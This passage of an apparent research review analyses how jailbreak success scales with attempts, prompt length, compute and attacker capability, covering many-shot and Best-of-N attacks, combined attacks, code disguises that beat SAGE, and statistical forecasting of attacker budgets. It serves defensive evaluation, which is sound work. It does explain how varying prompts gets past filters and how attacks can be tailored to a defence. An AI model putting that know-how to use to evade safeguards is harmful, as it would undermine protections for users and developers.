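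The table doesn't fully support that conclusion. On Llama-3.1-70B, harmful examples in a full window succeeded more than twice as often as harmless ones, so content still accounted for much of the effect. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, repeating a single example until it filled the window reduced success from about 14 per cent to between 1 and 3 per cent. All the tests with harmless or meaningless text also began with the instruction to drop safety rules, so they show that filler can make an existing jailbreak much more effective, but not that filler alone breaks a model.

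The most informative test of the learning account used the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. As the account predicts, harmful examples raised the attack's success rate and harmless ones did not. The tuned version was less vulnerable to harmful examples but more vulnerable to harmless ones. Models therefore seem to learn from the examples, an effect that training can partly suppress, and tuned models seem to have a second weakness when given long prompts. Kim and colleagues did not examine the models' internal workings, so the cause of the second weakness is unknown.

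The source of the examples may explain some of the disagreement with Anil's team. Kim and colleagues, who found no advantage in mixing topics, point out that they took their examples from public datasets, whereas Anil's team generated new ones. Developers may well have trained their models to refuse the public examples.

### Long prompts with nothing harmful in them

In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested longer prompts that contained no instruction to drop safety rules. They combined each of 80 HarmBench requests with harmless text on a related subject. As that text grew, the success rate rose from 24 to 59 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B, from 24 to 43 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 23 to 29 per cent on Gemini 2.0 Flash. On Mistral-7B it fell from 58 to 55 per cent, because the model refused less often but also became worse at carrying out the request.

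These results confirm that a model can become less safe without examples of compliance to imitate, so in-context learning cannot be the whole explanation. They do not support length as the whole explanation either. Unrelated text (random web-page code) had a much smaller effect on Llama-3.1-8B, which conflicts with Kim's results for placeholder text. Success also depended on the position of the request. On both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it was highest with the request at the beginning and lower with it at the end, where many-shot prompts put it. The loss of safety without examples therefore probably contributes less to many-shot attacks than the headline figures suggest.

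Shah and colleagues also tested many-shot jailbreaking on the same models. It raised success to 45 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B and 50 per cent on Gemini 2.0 Flash, roughly double the rates for a plain request. It made no difference on Qwen2.5-7B and cut success from 58 to 13 per cent on Mistral-7B. Gemini was the only one of the four models on which harmful examples produced a higher success rate than harmless text. The results vary more than one would expect if the attack worked through a mechanism shared by all language models.

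Their last experiment compared lengthening the prompt with repeating the attempt. An attacker with a budget of B tokens can make N = B/(100 + L) attempts, where 100 tokens is the typical length of a request and L is the length of the added text. The team estimated p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, from 100 runs of each request at each length. They then averaged 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds, over the requests. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, the best choice was about 1,000 tokens of added text and nine attempts. With 50,000, it was about 10,000 tokens of added text and five attempts. They conclude that adding some text always beats repetition alone.

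The method is biased towards longer prompts. With no added text, 50,000 tokens allow 500 attempts, but 100 runs are too few to measure the small values of p at which 500 attempts would often succeed. A request with a p of 0.3 per cent has a 74 per cent chance of showing no success in 100 runs, and the formula then treats it as unbreakable, although 500 attempts would break it 78 per cent of the time. The comparison also leaves out what it takes to produce the added text. Longer prompts may still be the better use of tokens on these models, but the experiment exaggerates their advantage.

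### Larger windows

Most of these measurements come from models released in 2023 and 2024, and they cover only a small part of the context windows now available. A million-token window would hold about 2,900 examples of the length that Anil's team used, 14 times as many as their longest prompt contained. A newer paper, *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026), includes Gemini 2.0 Flash, which has a window of that size, but its prompts for that model averaged 5,330 tokens, about 0.5% of the window.

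If the NLL law held with γ = 0.3, going from 205 to 2,900 examples would cut the part of the NLL above the floor by a little more than half. But Kim's team found the sharpest changes just before the window was full, which is a good reason not to rely on this extrapolation. Arora and colleagues left the last tenth of each window out of their fits because many models' performance deteriorated there, so their curves don't cover the region where Kim's team found these changes.

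For a developer, a margin stated in examples is less reliable than one stated in attempts, because success can rise, disappear and return as examples are added. With independent attempts, the success rate on a fixed list of requests can only rise as attempts increase, so a budget for reaching 50 per cent has a clear meaning. A test of Llama-3.1-70B that stopped at 256 examples would have measured a success rate of 4 per cent, but the same attack with 512 examples would have succeeded on most of the requests.

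## Can a small test forecast the attempts an attacker needs?

Making 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests takes up to 1.6 million queries, and a developer would have to repeat them for every new model and attack. A developer could instead make 100 attempts per request, which takes at most 15,900 queries, and use the results to estimate the success rate at higher numbers of attempts. The best published method predicts the success rate at ten times the tested number of attempts with an average error of less than two percentage points. Estimates of how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate are much less reliable.

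A developer may want to forecast the share of a list of requests that an attacker will break, the number of attempts that one request will take, or how soon a model with many users will first give harmful help. The answers can differ greatly. In the earlier Beta example, where 9 per cent of single attempts succeed, breaking 95 per cent of the list takes about 6,600 attempts per request. A request whose p is 0.01 per cent needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of success. But if each attempt uses a request picked at random from the list, 32 attempts in total give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

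### Extending the curve

Testers who have made M attempts on a request can calculate the success rate for any number of attempts N up to M, and need a forecast only for larger N. If k of the M attempts succeeded, the chance that N of them picked at random include at least one success is 1 − C(M − k, N)/C(M, N), where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. For example, two successes in 100 attempts give a 75 per cent chance of success at N = 50. Zhang and colleagues calculated their success rates this way.

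Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to the first 1,000 attempts and extrapolated it to the end of the run. The forecasts were off by 4.6 points on average, with errors of 4.4 points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio. They were accurate where final success was low, as on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and consistently too low where it was high. An exponent that rises with the number of attempts would make the forecasts too low.

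A small error in a forecast success rate can mean a large error in the number of attempts an attacker is expected to need. The true success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 10,000 attempts is 78 per cent. If a forecast were 4.4 points too low at that point, the same forecast line would not reach 78 per cent until about 22,000 attempts.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* objects to fitting a line in this way because ordinary regression treats the points on a curve as independent and equally noisy. Testers calculate all the points from the same attempts, and the noise varies with N. The early part of a curve may also have a different slope from the rest. For example, if the unbroken share is 0.9·N^(−0.5) + 0.1·N^(−0.1), the first term is larger at small N and the second at large N. A line through the points at 10 and 100 attempts predicts that 2.7 per cent of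 requests will be unbroken at 10,000, but the true share is 4.9 per cent.

The paper also found that regression forecasts were poor in practice and often gave success rates above 100 per cent. However, the regression it describes fits the logarithm of the success rate directly to the logarithm of N, whereas Hughes and colleagues' formula cannot give rates above 100 per cent. We can therefore infer little about their method from this result.

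### Fitting the difficulty of the requests

The alternative is to estimate how p varies between requests and calculate the curve from that. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted requests into bins by observed success rate, with the lowest bin holding requests too hard to succeed even once in the test. They then chose the distribution of p that best matched the number of requests in each bin. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method had about a tenth of line fitting's relative error in estimating the exponent, or could match its accuracy with 100 to 10,000 times less computation. On real data, they applied both methods to all the recorded attempts. The estimates roughly agreed, but no attempts were held back to test a forecast.

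*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* found that the binned method's forecasts were too low at large N. Its own method fits a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts on each problem. In one test on artificial data, using an average of four attempts per problem, it predicted success at 1,000 attempts with a typical error of about half a point, compared with 17 points for binning. This test favoured the new method because the true values of p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a special case of the Beta. The new method also came closest to the measured rates on maths, coding and jailbreak data. The jailbreak result is the weakest of the three, because the paper describes 10,000 recorded attempts per request, whereas the original Best-of-N runs stopped soon after the first success.

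The paper also proposes giving each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far. Easy problems provide little information about success at large N, so this method concentrates attempts on the harder ones, which are more informative. It helps most when a list has many easy problems and a few very hard ones. On a well-defended model, where nearly every request is hard, it has little or no advantage over splitting attempts evenly.

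### How SABER works

Feng and colleagues developed a similar method for jailbreaks, SABER, and tested it in more detail. The first step is to make n attempts at each request and count the successes, k.

It then finds the Beta distribution that makes those counts most likely. If p follows a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, the probability of k successes in n attempts is

P(k) = C(n, k) · B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

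where B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). A computer searches for the α and β that give the highest combined probability over all the requests. A simpler approach would take k/n as the exact value of p, but then a request with no successes in 100 attempts would have a p of exactly zero. In the formula above, a count of zero is compatible with any small p, and the counts for the other requests help to show which small values are plausible.

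The last step uses the fitted α, which is the attempt exponent b, to extend the curve from the measured success rate:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^b

The "anchored" version starts from a measured point, which removes the need for β and corrects part of the error if the requests do not quite follow a Beta distribution. In the Beta example, ASR@100 is 73.6 per cent and b is 0.4. Ten times as many attempts multiply the 26.4 per cent of requests still unbroken by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4, so the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 89.5 per cent, compared with an exact figure of 89.4.

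### How accurate are the forecasts?

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the same 159 HarmBench requests that Hughes's team had used. They combined three attacks, two target models and two judges, and made 10,000 attempts per request for each of the 12 combinations. They then drew 100 of those attempts at random, forecast ASR@1,000, and repeated this five times. The average error was 1.66 percentage points. A naive method, which takes k/n as the exact p for each request, had an average error of 12.04. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but the individual results average 1.66.)

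Both averages include some easy cases. In five of the 12 combinations, the measured success rate was above 98 per cent, which leaves little room for a forecast to be too low. The table shows results for random changes to the text, the attack closest to Best-of-N. The two judges were the HarmBench classifier and GPT-4.1-mini with written instructions.

| Target | Judge | Fitted b | Naive forecast | SABER forecast | Measured ASR@1,000 |
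|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench | 0.37 | 77.2% | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.31 | 67.0% | 82.5% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 0.81 | 81.1% | 96.4% | 97.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.54 | 65.4% | 88.9% | 88.0% |

SABER's average error on these four is 2.8 points, still far below the naive method's 19. Its largest error was about six points, on GPT-4.1-mini. With the fitted exponent of 0.31, that forecast implies an attacker would need about 3,900 attempts per request to reach a success rate of 88.6 per cent, but 1,000 were enough. Feng and colleagues say SABER's forecasts are more often too low than too high, so they tend to make a model look safer than it is.

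The choice of judge matters more than the forecasting error. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack reached 95 per cent success at 484 attempts when HarmBench judged the responses, but only 88 per cent by 1,000 attempts when the other judge did. Extending the second curve with its exponent of 0.54 gives about 5,100 attempts for 95 per cent. The team compared each forecast with later verdicts from the same judge, so the low error shows that SABER can predict what a judge will flag, which may differ from what an attacker could use. Nguyen and colleagues add that a judge's error rate can differ between attacks, which could change which attack appears stronger.

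The Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of the 12 combinations. It fitted worst where unusually many requests succeeded almost always or almost never. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, allow up to four Beta distributions in one fit, which can describe a set with several peaks. They tested it on maths and science questions, where the extra distributions were often unnecessary.

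The method's accuracy depended heavily on the number of questions. In forecasts of the average success rate over all numbers of attempts up to a target, it reduced the naive method's error from 4.64 points to 0.38 on a set of 3,600 questions, but only from 2.38 to 2.06 on sets of 30 to 53 questions. With five attempts at each of 30 questions, the 95 per cent confidence intervals at 60 attempts were 25 to 30 points wide, though they contained the measured value for all 20 models.

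Feng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They calculated that, for a Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4, testers with 10,000 attempts get the most accurate exponent by making about 10 on each of 1,000 requests. HarmBench has only 159 requests, so testers who already use all of them can add attempts only by making more on each.

### From a success rate to a budget

A developer who wants to state a margin has to turn the anchored formula round. If τ is the success rate that an attacker wants to reach, setting ASR@N equal to τ and solving for N gives

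N = n · [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ)]^(1/b)

Suppose ASR@100 is 60 per cent and τ is 95 per cent. The unbroken share must then fall from 40 to 5 per cent, a factor of eight. With b = 0.30, the attacker needs 100 · 8^(1/0.30), or about 102,000 attempts per request. The next table shows how much this estimate depends on b.

| Target success rate | b = 0.25 | b = 0.30 | b = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,600 | 1,000 | 720 |
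| 90% | 26,000 | 10,000 | 5,300 |
| 95% | 410,000 | 102,000 | 38,000 |
| 99% | 256 million | 22 million | 3.8 million |

A small percentage error in b produces a percentage error in N about ln(N/n) times as large, and this multiplier grows as the target moves further beyond the test. At 95 per cent and b = 0.30, it is about seven.

An uncertainty of 0.05 in b is realistic. Feng and colleagues derive a formula for the standard error of the fitted exponent, which gives about 0.04 for this example of 159 requests with 100 attempts each. The 95 per cent confidence interval for b then runs from 0.22 to 0.38, so an attacker could need anywhere from about 24,000 to 1.2 million attempts for 95 per cent success. This range assumes that the Beta distribution is exactly right. If the exponent rises as attempts accumulate, as it does in the data on small open models, the attacker would need fewer attempts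 than forecast.

The team tested the inverse formula on three combinations of attack, target and judge, with τ at 95 per cent and 200 attempts per request. It predicted 466 attempts where the measured number was 484, 382 where it was 320, and 197 where it was 223. These are good results, but every measured number was within 2.5 times the 200 attempts already made, and the fitted exponents were between 0.64 and 0.81, where the formula is much less sensitive. The paper does not test a case like the worked example, where b is 0.30 and the answer is a thousand times the number of attempts in the data.

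In Feng and colleagues' formula, a smaller exponent b means that risk grows more slowly, so an attacker needs more attempts to reach a high success rate. With the same 60 per cent success at 100 attempts, reaching 95 per cent takes about 3,200 attempts if b is 0.6 and 3.3 million if b is 0.2. Feng and colleagues also mistakenly write the opposite, that a small exponent means risk grows rapidly and a high success rate may take surprisingly few attempts.

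Some target success rates cannot be reached with any number of attempts. Feng and colleagues describe an extended model in which a fixed share of requests can never succeed. If that share were 6 per cent, no number of attempts would raise the overall success rate to 95 per cent. An evaluator cannot use a small test to tell requests that can never succeed from those that succeed very rarely.

### The budget for one request

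The fitted distribution, updated for the failures so far, can also help estimate how many more attempts a particular request will need. In the Beta example, a request that has failed 100 times has an even chance of succeeding within about 480 more attempts and a 90 per cent chance within about 33,000. The range is so wide because 100 failures leave p very uncertain.

This estimate assumes the request is typical of the list. That is doubtful for the most dangerous requests, which developers may have trained a model to refuse especially firmly. Without that assumption, a tester has only the results for that request. After 100 failures in a row, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that p is below about 3 per cent. If p were 3 per cent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 23 attempts.

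To show with the same confidence that p is below one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 attempts that all fail. An attacker would then need at least 6,900 attempts for an even chance of success. At roughly 20 cents per 100 attempts, the estimated price for GPT-4o in 2024, such a test would cost about $60 per request. A developer could easily afford this for the few requests that matter most. The result would apply only to the attack tested.

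### The first failure in a deployment

If many people each send one harmful query, the chance that at least one succeeds depends on the average of p, each query's chance of success. The easiest queries contribute most to that average. On a weak model, testers can measure the average directly. On a strong model, 1,000 test queries may all fail because the test missed a rare kind of query that accounts for most of the risk.

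Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how vulnerable a model would be to such queries. They chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 different queries for each. For most of the tests, they calculated the probability that the target model would reply with one particular harmful sentence. This calculation requires no repeated sampling and can detect probabilities far too small to show up in a few hundred attempts.

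The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Let Q(n) be the value of p that one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest p to expect among n queries. Jones and colleagues assume that the upper tail of −log(−log p) behaves like that of a Gumbel distribution, one of three standard forms for extreme values. This gives another power law:

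−log Q(n) = D · n^(−c)

Here D and c are constants that the team fitted to the ten highest values of p in the test. Suppose that Q(100) is one in a million and Q(1,000) is one in 10,000. The logarithm of Q has shrunk in magnitude by a third, and it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten in the number of queries. The highest p to expect is then about 0.2 per cent among 10,000 queries and 1.7 per cent among 100,000.

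To check the method, the team fitted it to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. The comparison method assumed that −log p follows a log-normal distribution across all queries. The table gives the typical factor by which each method's forecasts missed, calculated from the paper's average logarithmic errors.

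| Method | Queries tested | 10,000 queries | 50,000 queries | 90,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme value | 100 | 141 | 157 | 22 |
| Extreme value | 1,000 | 19 | 24 | 16 |
| Log-normal | 100 | 126 | 177 | 586 |
| Log-normal | 1,000 | 107 | 181 | 325 |

With 100 test queries, the extreme-value method was no better than the log-normal method at forecasting the result for 10,000 queries. With 1,000 test queries, it was clearly better for every number of queries forecast, though an error of a factor of 20 is still large. The figures for 90,000 queries are the least certain, because each set of 100,000 was large enough for only one such trial. Across all settings, 72 per cent of the extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the log-normal method. The extreme-value method's tendency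 to forecast too high is safer for a developer, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

The team also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when a model answers each of up to 500,000 queries once. This chance can be high even when each query is very unlikely to succeed. If 100,000 queries each have a 0.003 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95 per cent. Forecasts from 1,000 test queries were typically off by a factor of about 19, compared with more than 300 for the log-normal method.

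A model is much more likely to give useful help than to produce one exact sentence, because it can give the same information in many other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 10,000 queries and sampling at least 100 answers to each. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained a keyword for the substance. Their forecasts of the highest p (a query's probability of getting a harmful answer) were typically off by a factor of only 1.5, and were right 75 per cent of the time about whether it would exceed one half. This is the most realistic of their tests, but a keyword can also appear in a harmless answer, and sampling 100 answers per query takes a lot of compute.

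An attacker could use the same forecasts to decide how to spend a budget. The team used them to choose between many queries written by a cheap model and fewer from a better one. The choice was right 63 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 54 per cent from always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79 per cent of the time.

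The largest forecasts in these tests covered a few hundred thousand queries, while popular models answer billions. All of the tests drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, and no simulated user changed a query after a refusal. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* also excludes attackers who adapt their prompts, because its method needs a fixed p for each problem. An attacker who learns from refusals may find queries with a much higher p than any in the test, and the fitted tail contains no information about those queries.

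## Does the forecast survive a change of attack?

A forecast fitted to one attack can be badly wrong about another, even on the same model and the same requests. Feng and colleagues attacked GPT-4.1-mini with ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write jailbreak text. The attack succeeded on 66.9 per cent of the requests within 200 attempts and 75.2 per cent within 1,000. A power law in −log(ASR) fitted to those two points reaches 93 per cent at about 600,000 attempts. Jailbreak-R1, another language model trained for jailbreaking, succeeded on 93 per cent of the same requests within 50 attempts, as scored by the same judge.

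A developer measures the curve for one attack, but an attacker can choose a different one, combine several, or design a new one for the particular safeguard. This is the main objection to stating a safeguard's margin as an attacker's budget.

### Combined attacks

Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with a second attack by putting an opening text before each request and randomly varying the whole prompt. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the opening text was a many-shot prompt with 100 examples. Without the random variation, that prompt succeeded on only 6.3 per cent of the requests. For the other models, the opening text was one that an automated search had found to work on several requests. The table compares the combined attack with plain Best-of-N. The last column is calculated from the combined attack's results at 6,000 attempts and at the number of attempts in the fourth column.

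| Model (text input) | ASR@6,000, plain | ASR@6,000, combined | Combined attempts that match plain ASR@6,000 | Exponent, plain | Exponent, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74% | 89% | 218 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 97% | 149 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 57% | 353 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58% | 94% | 71 | 0.29 | 0.48 |

On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attempts needed for 74 per cent success fell from 6,000 to 218, a 28-fold reduction. The paper's introduction also gives a 28-fold reduction but puts the lower number at 274, which would make it 22-fold. Hughes and colleagues' abstract for the 2025 conference version leaves out the comparison.

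The combination changed the curves in different ways. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the exponent hardly changed, so the opening text mainly shifted the curve towards fewer attempts. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, the curve became steeper. If the plain attack's power law continued, the reduction in attempts would grow from 85-fold at 58 per cent success to more than 1,000-fold at 94 per cent. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the curve became flatter, and the reduction would shrink from 17-fold at 45 per cent to about fourfold at 57 per cent. Exponents based on two points are rough, but a developer who had measured only the plain attack could not have predicted whether the reduction would grow or shrink. A stronger attack may even change the form of the curve, as Halder and colleagues found with injected text.

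An attack that takes fewer attempts can still use more tokens. If the 100 examples were about as long as those Anil's team used, the opening text for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was some 34,000 tokens long, versus about 100 for a typical request. The 218 combined attempts would then use about 12 times as many input tokens as the 6,000 plain ones. The table also excludes the automated search, which took up to 120 queries for each group of four requests. However, an attacker needs to run the search only once and can then use the result on many requests.

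On Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the reduction in attempts was smaller with images than with text, at 17-fold and 18-fold. It was much larger on Gemini 1.5 Flash, where it took three combined attempts with images to match 6,000 plain ones, and 24 with audio.

Adding a second jailbreak method can also make many-shot prompts more effective. Anil and colleagues tested this by adding a second method to every example in the prompt. A simple change of wording raised the probability of a harmful answer at every prompt length. They also tried a string of characters that a computer search had tuned using a model's internals. It raised the probability greatly when there were no examples, but much less in longer prompts. They suspect that the string worked only at a particular position.

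Zhang and colleagues cite a test by Bugnot and colleagues (2026) of every ordered pair of twelve methods. Most of the pairs did no better than their parts, but an attacker needs only one that works.

### Which attack is strongest?

On GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text had a lower success rate than ADV-LLM at first but had overtaken it by the 15th attempt. The next table gives the success rates Feng and colleagues measured after 1,000 attempts, as scored by the HarmBench classifier.

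| Attack | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 75.2% | 100% |
| Random changes to the text | 92.6% | 97.6% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 99.97% | 98.7% |

ADV-LLM came last on GPT-4.1-mini and first on Llama, probably because the team used a version trained by attacking Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the Llama target. Their other judge gave lower success rates, but for each target the two judges ranked the attacks in the same order.

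The curves for two attacks can cross because success at one attempt depends on the average of p, while success after many attempts depends on the requests with the lowest p. Suppose one attack has a p of 50 per cent on half of the requests and almost zero on the rest, while another has a p of 10 per cent on all of them. At one attempt, the first succeeds on 25 per cent of the requests and the second on 10 per cent. By the seventh attempt, the second has succeeded on 52 per cent and the first on just under 50.

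The ranking can also depend on the defence. Zhang and colleagues made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests on Llama-3.1-8B, with and without two defences. SAGE instructs the model to assess a request before answering it, while Llama Guard 3 is a separate classifier that screens the request first. The table shows how many requests each attack succeeded on.

| Form of the prompt | No defence | SAGE | Llama Guard 3 |
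|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, repeated unchanged | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Random character changes | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| Varied paraphrases | 69 | not tested | 52 |
| Request disguised as code, repeated unchanged | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Varied paraphrases disguised as code | 99 | 74 | 57 |

Without a defence, random character changes and the repeated code disguise look about equally strong. Against SAGE, the character changes broke 3 requests and the code disguise broke 67, but against Llama Guard 3 the character changes did slightly better. An attack's rank on an undefended model is therefore a poor predictor of its rank on a defended one.

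The 67 includes some answers of little use to an attacker. When the team counted only answers with specific, usable details, the number fell to 24.

The table is better evidence that the code disguise matters than the paper's headline comparison, because the table compares attacks at the same number of attempts. There, the disguise raised the number of broken requests from 7 to 67. In the headline comparison, the disguise alone succeeded on at most 4.7 per cent of requests against SAGE and random character changes on at most 3 per cent, while the disguise combined with Best-of-N succeeded on 67 per cent. But the 4.7 per cent is for one attempt and the 67 per cent is for 100, so repetition alone could account for much of the gap.

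### When does another attempt count?

Two attempts with the same prompt can be independent for the model but not for a filter in front of it. A deterministic filter that checks only the prompt gives the same result for the same text, so if it blocks the first of 100 identical prompts, it will block the other 99.

Let g be the chance that a random version of a request gets past such a filter, and p the chance that the model then complies. If the attacker varies the prompt each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

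1 − (1 − g·p)^N

which approaches 100 per cent as N grows. If the attacker picks one version and repeats it, the chance is

g · [1 − (1 − p)^N]

which never exceeds g. With g at 10 per cent and p at 50 per cent, 100 varied attempts succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, but 100 copies of one prompt succeed only 10 per cent of the time.

The measurements on Llama-3.1-8B follow this pattern. Against Llama Guard 3, varying the text inside the code disguise raised the number of broken requests from 13 to 57. Against SAGE, the same change raised it from 67 to 74, which could easily be chance.

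However, a filter may respond in the same way to different prompts. Zhang and colleagues compared paraphrases with random character changes, using equally many distinct prompts of each kind. Paraphrases got past one filter on 26 fewer requests than character changes did, and past another filter on 33 more. A new attempt is a new test of a filter only if it changes something the filter responds to. A developer who measures a curve without a filter therefore cannot assume that N means the same thing once the filter is in place.

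A defence can also add randomness that helps the attacker. SAGE relies on the target model's own assessment of the request, and each attempt is another chance for that assessment to be wrong. In a separate run with the code disguise, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the number of requests broken from 96 to 83 on the undefended model and from 59 to 16 with SAGE. Much of the success against SAGE therefore came from random variation in the model's responses, including its assessments.

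These results make the team's check for genuine attempts, which counts distinct responses, harder to interpret. A filter returns the same standard refusal each time it blocks an attempt, so a low count can mean either that the experiment is faulty or that the defence is working.

### Comparing attacks by computation

Counting attempts also makes it hard to compare an attack that sends thousands of short prompts with one that takes a long time to improve a few. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) compared four kinds of attack by the number of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) each used. The four were optimization methods, self-refinement (where a language model revises its own prompts), selection from many samples, and genetic algorithms (which imitate natural selection).

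The team fitted a saturating exponential to each attack's success score. In its simplest form, this curve is

S = S_max · (1 − e^(−C/C₀))

where S is the success score, C is the computation spent, S_max is the ceiling and C₀ sets how quickly the attack approaches it. The attack reaches half of its ceiling at 0.69·C₀ and 90 per cent of it at 2.3·C₀, which is only 3.3 times as much computation. Beyond that, the attacker gains little by spending more on the same attack and would do better to switch to one with a higher ceiling.

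Wang and colleagues found that attacks based on rewriting prompts tended to use computation more efficiently than optimization methods, and made more progress from the same starting point. Prompt-based attacks also had high success rates, and their prompts were hard to detect. Success depended strongly on the goal, with misinformation typically easier to obtain than other harmful content. A single budget for a mixed list of goals can therefore hide large differences between topics.

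The most efficient attack at a small compute budget can be less effective than another at a large one. Suppose attack A has a ceiling of 60 per cent and a C₀ of 1 unit, while attack B has a ceiling of 95 per cent and a C₀ of 5. With one unit of computation, A scores 38 per cent and B 17 per cent. With five units, both score about 60 per cent, and only B can improve much further.

Computation is also an imperfect measure of cost. An attacker who uses a commercial service pays for tokens and may face a limit on attempts, while one who runs a downloaded model pays for hardware and electricity. The attack that takes the fewest arithmetic steps could also require the most attempts.

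*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* found that, as with chatbots, attack success rises smoothly with the attacker's computation for models that classify text, including those trained to resist attacks.

### More capable attackers

When one language model tries to jailbreak another, success depends on the attacker's ability as well as the resources it uses. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models, using attacks that imitate human testers. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

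The study describes this with a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve. If d is the attacker's capability minus the target's, the standard form is

ASR = 1 / (1 + e^(−(k·d + c)))

Here c sets the success rate when the two models are equally capable, and k sets how steeply success changes with the capability gap. Stronger attack methods shift the curve and make it steeper. If, for example, k = 2 and c = 0, an attacker one unit ahead of its target would succeed 88 per cent of the time, an equal attacker 50 per cent and an attacker one unit behind 12 per cent.

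On this account, a measured budget can become outdated even if the target does not change. A developer might test a model at release with the best attacker available, and a year later anyone could download a better one. In the example, an attacker that improved from one unit behind the target to level with it would raise its success rate from 12 to 50 per cent.

The relationship also affects how developers should interpret their own tests. If it holds for people, human testers will find fewer jailbreaks as models surpass them in capability. A falling success rate could then mean that the testers have fallen behind and that a more capable attacker would still succeed.

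Some pairs in the study do not fit the curve well. More capable models may also have had more safety training, so the gap in capability may not be the only cause. The curve also does not apply to plain Best-of-N, which changes prompts at random and needs no attacker model.

### Attacks designed for one defence

An attacker who studies a particular defence can make an earlier forecast useless. Extrapolating from plain Best-of-N's 5 per cent success rate against Cygnet, with an exponent of 0.3, gives a forecast of 67 per cent after about five million attempts. Hughes and colleagues report reaching that rate within 6,000 attempts because they had written a new system prompt with Cygnet's likely safeguards in mind. The prompt also made Cygnet refuse more often, even on harmless requests, so a better one might have raised the success rate further. But the attack works only where the attacker can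 write the system prompt, which users of an ordinary chat page usually cannot do.

SAGE is a similar case. Its developers reported that it stopped 99 per cent of attacks on average, and Zhang and colleagues confirmed that it held up well against both of their methods when each was used in its usual way. It failed when they gave the code disguise 100 attempts instead of one. The original figure may well be accurate for the attacks it covered, but it was a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could do. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier warnings from research on adversarial attacks that testing a defence against a single attack overstates its strength.

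### An upper bound on the budget

A curve for a known attack is still useful, because it limits how strong a developer can claim a safeguard is. If a known attack breaks half of a list of requests within 1,000 attempts each, an attacker with the same access needs at most 1,000 attempts per request to do the same. A better attack can only lower that number. If the attackers the developer worries about can make 5,000 attempts per request, the safeguard has failed.

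The bound is firm only within the measured range. Beyond that range, the budget is a forecast, which could be too low if some requests can never be jailbroken or if the judge counted refusals as successes.

Testing several attacks tightens the bound. An attacker who does not know which of k attacks is best can rotate between them, giving each N attempts out of a total of k·N, so not knowing the best attack multiplies the attempts needed by at most k. Rotation can also break more requests than any single attack would, because different attacks may work on different requests. Developers who test several attacks should therefore report each attack's success rate and also the share of requests broken by at least one attack.

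A lower bound on the number of attempts an attacker needs would require knowledge of every possible prompt. Suppose a developer could prove that no prompt has a probability above p_max of getting a harmful answer to a given request, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The chance of success within N attempts would then be at most N·p_max, even for an attacker who learned from every refusal. With a p_max of 1 in 10,000, a 50% chance of success would take at least 5,000 attempts.

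Testing an attack can show that p_max is higher than the developer believed, but it cannot establish p_max, because it cannot rule out a worse prompt. There are far too many possible prompts to try, and the most important are those nobody has thought of yet. For example, ten thousand failed attempts with random capitals are good evidence about that attack but reveal very little about whether disguised code would work.

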